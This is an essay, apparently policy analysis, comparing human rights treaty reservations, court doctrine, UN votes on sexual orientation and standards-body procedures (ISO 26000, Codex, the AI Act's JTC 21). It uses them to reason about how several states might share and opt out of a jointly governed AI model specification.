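The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW) dates from 1979 and has 189 parties. Under Article 2, states undertake to end discrimination in their laws. Article 16 gives women and men the same rights in marriage and divorce. A state may join with a reservation, a formal statement that exempts it from all or part of a provision. The reservation must be compatible with the convention's "object and purpose".

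The United Nations' official record of parties and their conditions, *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women*, shows that many governments used this option to protect religious or family law. Egypt accepts Article 2 only where it does not conflict with Sharia. Explaining its reservation to Article 16, Egypt says that a wife needs a judge's ruling to divorce and a husband does not, because he has to maintain her. Algeria puts its Family Code above Article 16. Israel keeps rules that bar women from serving as judges in some religious courts, and India will not interfere in a community's personal affairs "without its initiative and consent". Malta reserved the right to tax a wife's income as her husband's.

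Some reservations are much more precise than others. Kuwait rejects one paragraph on nationality because Kuwaiti law gives a child the father's nationality, so the effect of its reservation is clear. Brunei's reservation covers every provision that may be contrary to its constitution or to "the beliefs and principles of Islam", so a woman in Brunei cannot tell from it which rights she has.

Other states may object to reservations. In March 1986, Sweden called reservations by Thailand, Tunisia, Bangladesh and others incompatible with the convention, in a statement reproduced in *Objections Made to Other States Parties Reservations and Declarations*. The Netherlands objected in 1997 to reservations that invoke national law, including Algeria's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Objections rarely had consequences, because the objecting states usually kept the treaty in force with the state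 they criticised. Bangladesh has since dropped two of the four items on Sweden's list, and Mauritania narrowed a blanket reservation to two provisions in 2014. It is hard to know whether the objections contributed to these changes.

In *General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1994), the Human Rights Committee claimed the power to decide which reservations to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights were acceptable, instead of leaving that to governments. At the time, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had entered a total of 150 reservations. The committee reasoned that ordinary treaties are exchanges, so a state that loses something by another's reservation has a motive to object. Human rights treaties, however, benefit people inside each state. If Brunei denies a right to Bruneian women, Sweden loses nothing, so the silence of other governments doesn't show that the reservation is acceptable. The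 committee said that a reservation had to be specific, and that an unacceptable one would normally have no effect, leaving the state bound by the whole treaty.

The comment also listed rights that no state could reserve, including the right to torture, to deny freedom of religion or to permit advocacy of racial or religious hatred. The last item contradicted the reservation on incitement that the United States had made two years earlier. The US government replied in *United States of America* that the comment "appears to go much too far". The UK government was more polite, writing in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* that general comments are not binding but "command great respect".

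The committee applied its theory in 1999. Trinidad and Tobago had accepted the procedure for individual complaints, except for complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. When one of those prisoners, Rawle Kennedy, complained anyway, the committee held the exception invalid. Trinidad left the procedure the following year, so everyone else in the country lost the right to complain too.

A state can enter reservations in good faith. Eric Neumayer found in *Qualified Ratification* (2007) that liberal democracies enter more reservations than other states do, which fits the idea that a government with independent courts is careful about what it signs.

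B might enter either of two reservations to cover the sixteen-year-old's case. The first would apply the rule on advice to young people "subject to national family values", which would let whoever builds B's national version have it tell the boy that he is ill. The second would say: "In B, the model will not discuss sexual orientation with users under eighteen. It will tell them so and give the number of a general youth helpline." Developers could train the model to follow this, the other owners could test whether it did, and the boy would know to look elsewhere. Unlike the committee, the owners could also refuse to release a national version that goes too far, although B might then leave, as Trinidad did.

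### "Arbitrary or unlawful"

Drafters can also write limits into the right itself. Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Unlike the article on expression, it has no list of permitted aims, so whether interference is allowed depends almost entirely on those two adjectives. If the article banned only unlawful interference, a parliament could authorise any surveillance it liked. The word "arbitrary" extends the ban to interference under bad laws, and the committee explained in its *General Comment No. 16* (1988) that even interference allowed by law must be reasonable in the circumstances.

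A lawful interference with privacy can still be arbitrary, as the UN Human Rights Committee found in 1994. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, had complained about a Tasmanian law against sex between men, which Tasmania defended on grounds of public health and morals. The committee found the interference arbitrary because criminal penalties were not a reasonable way to prevent HIV and Tasmania did not enforce them. It also read "sex" in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights' ban on discrimination as including sexual orientation. Australia overrode the law by federal statute that year, and Tasmania repealed it in 1997.

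Suppose the specification says that the model must not help anyone interfere arbitrarily or unlawfully with a person's privacy. The police officer in B can easily argue that identifying the marchers is lawful, since the march had no permit and B's law lets police identify participants. Whether the model may help then depends on whether identifying them would be arbitrary.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Council of Europe members, decided a very similar case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had used facial recognition to trace a man who rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist, and a Russian court fined him for not announcing his demonstration. The European Court found this use of the technology highly intrusive and saw no pressing need for it, because he had been peaceful.

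On that reasoning, the model should refuse if the woman only marched. If she threw a bottle that injured someone, and a judge approved the search, identifying her might be justified. But the model can't check any of this from an uploaded photograph and an officer's account. The owners would do better to forbid such identification in ordinary use and allow exceptions only through a separate procedure in which staff first verify the court order.

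### Two new treaties, with different exits

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, allows almost no reservations, but its text gives states some choice over how it applies. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international human rights law. It also excludes national defence. The European Union wanted binding obligations for companies, while the United States and several other non-European participants wanted the convention to cover only the public sector. As a compromise, its obligations bind public authorities and companies acting for them. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities and declare how it will do so.

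The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act. By October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members.

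Both opt-outs would matter to the protester. If a model specification had a similar security exception, B could assign the policing of marches to its security service, and the privacy rule would no longer protect the people who most need it. An employer who wanted to know which staff had marched would be a private user, so whether the model could help would depend on how each state had chosen to treat companies.

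The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian proposal, has a wider membership and weaker protections. Police in one country can use it to obtain electronic evidence from another for any serious crime, meaning one punishable by at least four years in prison. Walker and Oliveira (2024) identify the main safeguards in *The final call*. Under Article 6(2), nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Article 24 requires safeguards such as judicial review, but largely leaves their content to domestic law. Article 40(22) lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their religion, political opinions or similar reasons.

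On 8 August 2024, with the text almost finished, Iran asked for votes on deleting several provisions. The results below are from Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). The last column gives the share of yes and no votes that favoured keeping the provision.

| What Iran wanted to delete | For deleting | Against | Abstaining | Share for keeping |
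|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), on the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | 82% |
| "Without right" in the crime of child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 | 69% |
| An option to limit that crime to real people or visual images | 51 | 94 | 10 | 65% |
| "Without right" in the crime of sharing intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 | 72% |
| A paragraph on the legal age for intimate images | 34 | 99 | 19 | 74% |

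Russia and India voted with Iran on the treaty's human rights paragraph, according to the Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*. Iran won about twice as much support for a deletion that it presented as protecting children. It argued that nobody can have a "right" to exploit a child, while those who wanted to keep the words sought to avoid criminalising police who handle child abuse material as evidence. Iran also lost votes on Article 24 and Article 40(22), and the committee then approved the whole text without a vote.

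One provision survived because of a ruling by the chair. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and the chair ruled that the draft stood unless two thirds voted to delete something. Iran thought whoever wrote a disputed provision should have to call the vote, so that keeping it would need two thirds. With the same votes, Iran's rule would have removed only the option in the third row, which had 94 supporters and would have needed 97. In a joint project, the equivalent ruling would determine how much power goes to whoever writes the first draft of the specification.

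Most of the surviving safeguards allow states to protect people but don't require them to. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that most of the surveillance powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. If B asked A for the protester's messages, A could refuse because B wanted to punish her for her politics, but it would not have to. The list of grounds for refusal does not include sexual orientation. A government could, but need not, read it into "sex", as the Human Rights Committee did in Toonen's case.

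Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by early December 2026, though not the United States. Only three of the required 40 had ratified it. One was Qatar, which rejects the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Sharia, national law and its "social and cultural values", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar presumably objects to the exceptions in those articles rather than to the offences they create. Russia, which asked for the treaty, plans to ratify it only with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. States have also not agreed on how outside groups may take part in reviewing the convention, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary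 Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*.

### Regional declarations

Neighbouring states sometimes write their own text instead of each opting out of a global one. Asian governments met in Bangkok in spring 1993 to prepare for a world conference on human rights. In their declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. At the conference in Vienna that June, governments from every region kept the phrase but reversed its effect by declaring that, although states must bear particularities in mind, they have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political or cultural system.

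The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) went further in their Human Rights Declaration of 2012. It says that the realisation of rights must be considered "in the regional and national context" and that people must balance rights with duties, and a general clause allows limits on rights for reasons including public order and public morality. The declaration improves on the Covenant in one respect by mentioning personal data in its privacy article, but it does not mention sexual orientation. Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, criticised the balancing of rights against duties, and local campaign groups rejected the text. Asian campaigners had also responded to the Bangkok governments in 1993 by issuing their own declaration in favour of universal rights.

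A regional version of the model would be cheaper than ten national ones, and B's neighbours could hold B to its promises. But governments in the same region may all want to watch their critics. Under a clause like ASEAN's, the officer would cite public order and the boy's government would cite public morality, so the regional text would not settle either case.

### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights lets states differ without changing the text of the Convention. When it reviews a restriction on a right, it leaves national authorities some leeway, called the margin of appreciation, and the size of that leeway often decides the case.

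*Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included frank advice on sex. English police seized more than a thousand copies and a court fined the publisher, although the book was on sale in much of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by 13 votes to 1. It reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what was necessary because they were in constant contact with their own societies. It added that their decisions remained subject to European supervision, and that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

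The court extended this leeway to religion in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994). A cinema in Innsbruck planned to show a satirical film that portrayed God as senile and Jesus as feeble. Austria seized the film before the first screening, although only adults and older teenagers could attend and the programme warned them what to expect. The judges ruled by 6 votes to 3 that Austria had not violated the convention. The majority gave weight to religious peace in Tyrol and to the feelings of its Catholics, who made up 87% of the population. The dissenters pointed out that nobody had to watch the film.

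An Austrian court fined a woman €480 for telling a seminar of about thirty people that Muhammad's marriage to Aisha amounted to paedophilia. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted the fine. It held that the Austrian courts had carefully weighed her rights against those of believers and had reason to think her remarks lacked a sufficient factual basis and could disturb religious peace.

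This court might therefore uphold a ban on the landlord sketch, while the Human Rights Committee might find against it, because the Committee rejects both blasphemy laws and the use of the margin of appreciation to judge limits on speech.

The leeway shrinks when a case concerns intimate life or when most European states already agree. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the court struck down Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men. The case concerned morals, as *Handyside* had, but the law intruded on the most private part of a person's life, and most member states had dropped such laws. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the court ruled against Britain for indefinitely storing the DNA of people it had never convicted, which hardly any other member state did. It added that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance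 between the technology's benefits and privacy. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), it ruled against Lithuania, which had labelled a book of fairy tales harmful to children under fourteen because two of the tales featured same-sex couples.

A review panel for the joint model could work in the same way and give B more room on satire than on either the protester or the boy. But an appeal to consensus is harder to justify with so few states. Among more than forty European states, an isolated practice stands out. Among A, B and C, two governments make a consensus, and admitting three new members could turn B from the exception into the norm without any change in the boy's situation. Eyal Benvenisti's *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999) makes an argument that applies well to the boy. It holds that courts should not defer to national majorities where minorities are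 at risk, because the majority's view is what the minority is challenging in court.

### Sexual orientation at the United Nations

No UN human rights treaty names sexual orientation, so states have argued about it in resolutions. In November 2010, a General Assembly committee was working on a resolution against unlawful killings. Earlier versions had listed killings over sexual orientation among those governments should investigate. African and Islamic states replaced the reference to sexual orientation with "discriminatory reasons on any basis", and the full Assembly restored it a month later. States disagreed about whether to name gay people as victims, though hardly anyone defended killing them.

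| Year | Body and question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (November) | Assembly committee, remove "sexual orientation" from the text on killings | 79 | 70 | 17 |
| 2010 (December) | General Assembly, restore the words | 93 | 55 | 27 |
| 2011 | Human Rights Council, first resolution on sexual orientation and gender identity | 23 | 19 | 3 |
| 2014 | Human Rights Council, second resolution | 25 | 14 | 7 |
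| 2016 (June) | Human Rights Council, appoint an independent expert | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| 2016 (November) | Assembly committee, let the expert's work go ahead | 84 | 77 | 17 |
| 2019 | Human Rights Council, renew the expert's mandate | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | Human Rights Council, renew it again | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| 2025 | Human Rights Council, renew it again | 29 | 15 | 3 |

The vote counts show no steady trend, partly because the Council's membership changes every year. None of the votes was unanimous, and several would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The 2016 resolution passed only after opponents had added paragraphs on respect for regional, cultural and religious value systems. It still created a post whose holder could visit countries and write reports, which the general phrase "on any basis" had never led to.

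States would probably agree more readily to a shared core that forbade discrimination "on any basis" than to a rule that named sexual orientation, which would probably fail. The broader wording would do little for the boy, because B could say that it refuses such advice to every sixteen-year-old. A rule about conduct would help him more, such as one forbidding the model to disclose what a young person tells it about their sexuality. Some governments might accept that rule on privacy grounds without endorsing anything about equality.

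### Whether the treaties changed anything

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) was the first large attempt to measure what governments did after agreeing to human rights treaties. Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty often did no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes did worse. Hathaway suggested that ratifying can improve a government's reputation and reduce the pressure on it to change.

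Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003) that the measures were poor and the design could not isolate the treaty's effect. States choose whether to join, and a government may join because it has a problem with torture or because it has already solved one. Beth Simmons addressed this in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) with statistical methods that try to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. She found improvements mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm autocracies, where people had a motive to use the treaty and some chance of succeeding in court or through protest. Daniel Hill's *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), which matched similar countries, had less encouraging results on torture but found that CEDAW improved women's political rights,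 even though its reservations are among the broadest.

Christopher Fariss then questioned the data. Most studies rely on scores drawn from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. If monitors in 2005 counted as torture a beating that their predecessors in 1980 would have ignored, a country could improve and keep the same score. Since more states join treaties as time passes, the stricter standard makes treaties look useless or harmful. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) estimated how the standard shifted between 1949 and 2010, using records of mass killings as a steadier comparison. With that correction, the link between ratifying the torture convention and how well states treated people changed from negative to positive.

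David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed Fariss's finding of improvement in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They argued that mass killing may have declined for separate reasons, and that in Fariss's model this decline also improved the estimates for torture and imprisonment. When they changed this part of the model, most of the improvement disappeared. Fariss has defended the original result. Later evidence on treaties across subjects is mostly discouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies for *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022) and found consistent success only for trade and finance treaties. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help.

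The finding that treaties work where local people can use them has held up better than any estimate of their average effect, and it is also the most useful finding for a joint project. A rule against identifying protesters would be more effective in B if journalists, lawyers and researchers there could test B's version of the AI and publish the failures. Negotiators might protect the woman with the banner better by insisting on that access than by strengthening the adjective before "interference".

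### Which rules could survive an opt-out

An opt-out does the least damage when it affects only the state that makes it, and the people affected can see it and look elsewhere for help. B does not let the model write religious satire, so the drama student loses its help, but she can write the sketch herself. States could also differ on crude language, or on how old a user must be before the model discusses contraception.

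A rule against helping to build biological weapons would fail if even one state opted out, because a weapon designed in B can kill people in A. If B opts out of the privacy rule, the harm to the protester may never leave B. But the opt-out would still defeat the rule's purpose, because the rule protects her mainly from her own government, which is the one asking to be exempt. The reasoning in General Comment No. 24 is similar. The same argument applies to rules against secretly reporting users to the authorities or deceiving citizens on a government's behalf.

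B could opt out of having the model warmly encourage the boy to come out, though he would be somewhat worse off. B should not be able to stop the model from telling him that it can't discuss the subject, keeping his confidence, or giving him emergency help if he is in danger. If B insisted that the model inform his parents, the other owners would have to decide whether they wanted B in the project on those terms.

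All this is harder when users cross borders. Suppose the boy's family moves from A to B. If the applicable version depends on where his phone is, the model that discussed his question last week will refuse this week, and the old conversation may still be on his phone, where his father could see it. If the version depends on where he opened his account, B's reservation won't cover thousands of residents who opened theirs elsewhere. A tourist from A might ask in B whether he and his boyfriend can safely share a hotel room. A version that avoids the subject could leave him unaware that he risks arrest. Every national version should therefore have to warn users about criminal penalties, which are already public.

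If the protester flees to A and an officer in B uploads a photograph taken there, an exemption for B's police would affect someone living under A's law. The European court considered a related problem in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), where two men living abroad complained about British interception. The judges held that British obligations applied because the interference happened in Britain, where the agencies intercepted and examined the messages. By analogy, B would be responsible for what its officers do with the model, wherever the protester is. But this would help her little if B has made a reservation to the very rule at issue. The owners could limit the exemption to people inside B, but a photograph of a face does not show which country the person is in.

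B would also notice its residents connecting through A to get A's version, and might ask the other owners to verify where each user lives. Verification means collecting identity documents or location data, and a record of which teenagers in B had tried to reach A's version would endanger the boy whatever answer he got from the model.

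## How standards bodies handle disputes over values

The owners of a joint model could also leave the privacy rule to a committee of experts, as standards bodies do. These committees write shared rules on subjects from screw threads to food additives, and countries can use the rules without signing a treaty. The largest standards body, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a private federation of national standards bodies from more than 160 countries. Most of its work is uncontroversial, but some committees at ISO and other bodies have had to deal with sexuality, religion and surveillance.

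### From working draft to final ballot

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure that ISO shares with the IEC, its sister body for electrical engineering. A new project needs the support of two thirds of the committee members who vote, and at least four or five of them must promise to send experts. The experts form a working group and write a working draft. They act in a personal capacity, so an expert from B does not formally speak for B.

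The committee then circulates a committee draft to its national members, usually for eight weeks. Members send written comments, and the committee has to respond to every one. It may go through several drafts before the chair decides that there is consensus, which ISO defines as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Only opposition from an "important part of the concerned interests" counts, and the chair and the committee's staff judge whose interests are concerned and whether an objector is important enough. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection before going ahead, but consensus does not require unanimity, so they may go ahead if they fail.

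Next, all of ISO's national members can vote on an enquiry draft. It is approved if at least two thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If members want technical changes, the committee revises the text and usually puts it to a final ballot with the same thresholds. After that, nobody may change its technical content.

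In a small group, the quarter limit matters more than the two-thirds rule. Among A, B and C, a single vote against is a third of the total, so each state would have a veto. In a project with seven members, it would take two votes to block a proposal.

A country's vote against a draft also counts only if it comes with comments "of a technical nature". If B wrote only that a draft offended its religion, the committee's manager might have to query the vote, and ISO's technical management board would settle any disagreement. This gives B a reason to present a religious objection as a technical one.

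ISO does not let hosts charge for attending meetings, but experts' employers usually pay for their travel and working time. A company that sells facial recognition can afford to send an engineer to every meeting on a privacy standard, while a member of the public may have no employer with a reason to send them. Journalists may not attend, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said.

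### ISO 26000 and the words "sexual orientation"

In 2005, ISO began writing ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility for every kind of organisation. *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* (Ward, 2011) recounts that ISO's own advisers had told it to avoid issues "that can only be resolved through political processes". Ward took part in the negotiations for an environmental institute. The advice was hard to follow because the guide covered human rights, labour and consumer protection.

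ISO made an unusual effort to include people from outside industry. A country could send six experts, one each from government, industry, labour, consumer groups and non-governmental organisations, and one from a mixed group that included academics and consultants. Each country had one vote, and its experts had to agree on how to use it. Atler (2011), in *The Impact of the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Representative*, calls this a "double level of consensus". ISO (2010) reports that 436 experts and 195 observers from 94 countries were involved by early 2010. The organisers raised money to help poorer participants attend, although English was the only working language. Over eight meetings, the group dealt with more than 25,000 comments.

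The 2009 draft listed sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. Many national delegations objected, in identical words, that this "conflicts with religion, national laws and local culture". In the enquiry ballot that closed in February 2010, 18 of the 78 counted votes were against the draft, which would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. Eight of the 18 came from Bahrain, Iran, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though not all eight had commented on sexual orientation.

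At the last meeting, in Copenhagen that May, the experts replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships". Six of the eight countries then voted for the final text, while Iran abstained and Libya did not vote. The United States, Cuba, India, Turkey and Luxembourg were the only countries to vote against it, and they had no obvious shared reason. India's government experts, for example, had feared that richer countries would use the guide as an excuse to keep out Indian goods.

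The compromise protects some people better than others. A company that dismisses a man for living with another man goes against the guide, but one that refuses to hire a single man because it thinks he is gay can say that no relationship was involved. The two removed words also divided the UN that year, so ISO's much larger majority does not show that experts had found an answer that diplomats had missed.

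China's delegation objected more broadly, wanting a principle of "respect for difference" to take precedence over international norms. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2010) reported that China lobbied other countries to vote against the draft. The experts eventually advised organisations to consider cultural, political and other diversity "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour", and China voted in favour. Governments had taken a similar approach in Vienna in 1993.

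The experts also had to decide what an organisation should do when national law conflicts with international norms. China insisted that national law must always prevail, while some campaigners wanted a global minimum standard. Under the published guide, organisations should obey the law but respect the norms "to the greatest extent possible" and, in serious cases, review whether to go on working in that country. A joint project could adapt this rule. If B's law forbade the model to advise the sixteen-year-old about coming out, the model would not advise him but would still give him everything the law allowed, such as a helpline number. This would help him more than vague wording would, provided someone worked out beforehand what B's law allows.

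Governments could accept these compromises partly because ISO 26000 is only advice. Nobody can obtain a certificate for following it, and it uses "should" throughout. When ISO reviewed the guide in 2014, 20 of the 29 countries that expressed a view wanted to leave it unchanged.

### Beef hormones, ractopamine and "other legitimate factors"

Codex Alimentarius is a commission of governments, run by two UN agencies, that sets food standards. It prefers consensus but can adopt a standard by a simple majority. Countries need not follow its standards, but since 1995 WTO rules have made them a benchmark for national food safety rules. A country that wants stricter limits may have to justify them with a scientific assessment of the risk.

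In July 1995, Codex voted by secret ballot to approve standards for growth hormones in beef, which American farmers used and Europe had banned. The vote was 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions. At the same session, Codex adopted principles that based its decisions on scientific evidence but also let it consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. Countries that agreed on how much health protection was needed but differed on other considerations could decline to accept a standard without blocking it. In 2001, Codex limited the other factors in worldwide standards to those that countries can accept worldwide, a condition few disputed values could meet.

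Europe kept its ban. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that Europe had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Europe still did not lift the ban, and from 1999 the United States put punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The United States and Europe settled in 2009, with Europe agreeing to import more beef from cattle raised without hormones.

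A similar dispute arose over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. When Codex failed to agree on limits for it in 2011, the American trade office, USTR, complained that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority. A year later, Codex approved the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. The American agriculture secretary said the vote affirmed "the pre-eminent role of science", according to USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack* (2012).

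| Ballot | Votes in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, beef hormones (1995) | 33 of 62 | 53.2% |
| ISO 26000, committee draft (2009) | 46 of 69 | 66.7% |
| ISO 26000, enquiry draft (2010) | 60 of 78 | 76.9% |
| ISO 26000, final draft (2010) | 72 of 77 | 93.5% |
| Codex, ractopamine (2012) | 69 of 136 | 50.7% |

Neither Codex standard would have passed an ISO ballot. The Council of the European Union, where member governments meet, complained after the ractopamine vote that such slim majorities undermine the credibility of Codex standards.

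Europe's stated objection to ractopamine was also scientific. In a statement reproduced in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the European Commission said there was too little data to rule out a health risk. But the Council also pointed out that the EU prohibits the use of any veterinary drug to promote growth. Better data on ractopamine would probably not have changed Europe's vote, because many Europeans objected to the practice itself. WTO rules gave them a reason to talk about safety instead.

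Codex members disagreed over whether farmers should be allowed to use ractopamine. Codex does not decide that question and sets only the amount of a drug that may remain in meat, as UN News (2012) explained. The United States could therefore truthfully say that the standard concerned only safe residues. But a residue limit made it easier to challenge other countries' bans, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, so the standard also affected the dispute over the drug's use.

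After losing the vote, the EU kept its ban on ractopamine, which also covered imports. China and Russia, which had also opposed the drug, went on restricting it. By early 2020, two of the largest American pork producers, JBS and Tyson, had stopped giving it to their pigs so they could sell to China. The losing side's large markets influenced farmers more than the standard did. In a joint project, a member with many users might similarly get its way after losing a vote, by threatening to buy a different model.

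### Halal food and the importing country's judgment

In 1997, Codex adopted guidelines on when a seller may call food halal, meaning permitted under Islamic law. The guidelines list forbidden animals and describe how to slaughter permitted ones. Muslims disagree about some of the details. For example, many Hanafi scholars reject shellfish, while other schools permit it.

In the preamble to its halal guidelines, Codex accepted that Islamic schools of thought differ on which animals are lawful and how to slaughter them, and it left the interpretation to the authorities of the importing country. To stop importing countries from abusing this freedom, it added that they should in principle accept certificates from the exporting country's religious authorities, unless they can justify a further requirement.

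The arrangement suits halal food because a strict importer can turn away a shipment without changing what anyone elsewhere eats. It might also suit the landlord sketch, since the owners could agree on what counts as religious satire and let B decide whether to allow it within B. They could also borrow the rule on certificates, so that if A had tested the model's medical advice, B would accept the result unless it could explain why its users needed something different. The number of national versions would then grow more slowly.

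The arrangement would fail the woman with the banner for the same reason an opt-out from the privacy rule would. The halal case was also easier because the schools share a value and disagree mainly about how to apply it, so Codex never had to decide whether people should eat halal food.

### The European committee for the AI Act

European governments have already asked a standards committee to deal with surveillance and discrimination by AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but leaves most of the detail to standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21, to write them. Developers may ignore the standards, but those who follow them are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, which makes these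 standards more powerful than ISO 26000.

JTC 21 deals with fundamental rights largely by prescribing a process. A developer has to identify who could be harmed, estimate the risk, reduce it and record the result. This is sensible for many harms. For example, a standard can specify how to measure how often a face recognition system misidentifies people. But it cannot settle whether the police should use the system to search for someone in the first place. The EU's legislators negotiated that question themselves, and wrote bans and conditions on police use of face recognition into the AI Act.

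The risks that remain are harder to deal with, because somebody has to decide when a risk to a person's privacy is acceptable. If the standard doesn't specify this, the developer who wants to sell the system decides. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the draft Act would hand such choices to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but only national standards bodies can vote.

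The European Commission reviews the committee's standards before they gain legal effect, and can write its own specifications if the committee fails. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that form part of EU law. ISO, by contrast, charged for ISO 26000 even though many of the people who wrote it wanted it to be free.

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025, partly because it insisted on consensus. That October, CEN and CENELEC saved time by requiring less consensus. They let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if it had passed the enquiry ballot. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027,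 largely because the standards were not ready.

ISO and the IEC have their own joint AI committee, SC 42, where no comparable dispute over values has become public. But one of its definitions shows how a value can enter a standard without one. SC 42's guidance on risk management follows ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and these are mainly the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The Commission's research centre pointed out in 2024 that the AI Act instead concerns risks to people. Under SC 42's definition, a company that sold face recognition to B's police would count a lawsuit as a risk, but would count the protester's arrest only if her freedom were among the company's objectives.

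### How standards differ from treaties

Standards bodies are usually faster than treaty negotiators. ISO cancels a project that does not reach its final ballot within three years, though it can extend the deadline once by up to a year. ISO 26000, which followed special rules, took five and a half years from the first meeting to adoption. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took almost two decades.

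ISO also requires a committee to review each new standard within five years, and later reviews can be up to twelve years apart. That schedule is far too slow for a model specification. For texts that need frequent changes, ISO can appoint a maintenance agency, a small body with delegated power to update them. The owners of a joint model would probably need a similar body, and would have to decide which rules it could change without asking them.

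Experts who don't speak for their governments can try out a compromise without committing anyone. But Ward observed that the government experts on ISO 26000 had less freedom than the other experts, because the positions they took could count as evidence of what their states accept as law. A government can also disown a compromise that its expert accepted, so it is better to hold a ballot before training a model on it.

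Secrecy can make agreed wording harder to interpret later. When the Human Rights Committee interpreted the softened clause on changing religion, anyone could check what Saudi Arabia's delegate had said about it in 1960. ISO committees keep minutes, but under the present rules staff destroy any recordings once members approve the minutes. If a model specification were drafted under similar rules, the people writing the training examples might have little evidence of what the drafters meant by a phrase like "personal relationships".

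The most important difference for a joint project is that countries adopt these bodies' standards voluntarily. A country can vote for an ISO standard and never use it, or lose a Codex vote and keep its own law. States could not opt out of the shared core of a joint model, so consensus would be harder to reach than in these committees, even with the same people following the same procedure.

### Whether technical work settles disputes over values

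Some people who work on standards hope that technical drafting will resolve disputes over values, because participants must agree on particular sentences instead of arguing about principles. ISO 26000 is a good example. In early 2008, its draft variously told organisations to support, respect, promote and advance human rights, without making clear how much a company owed to anyone. That spring John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, published a framework under which states must protect people's rights and companies must at least respect them, which includes checking whether their own activities do harm. The experts rewrote the draft to match. Atler, who chaired the group working on human rights, found that this resolved several differences and increased support for that part of the guide.

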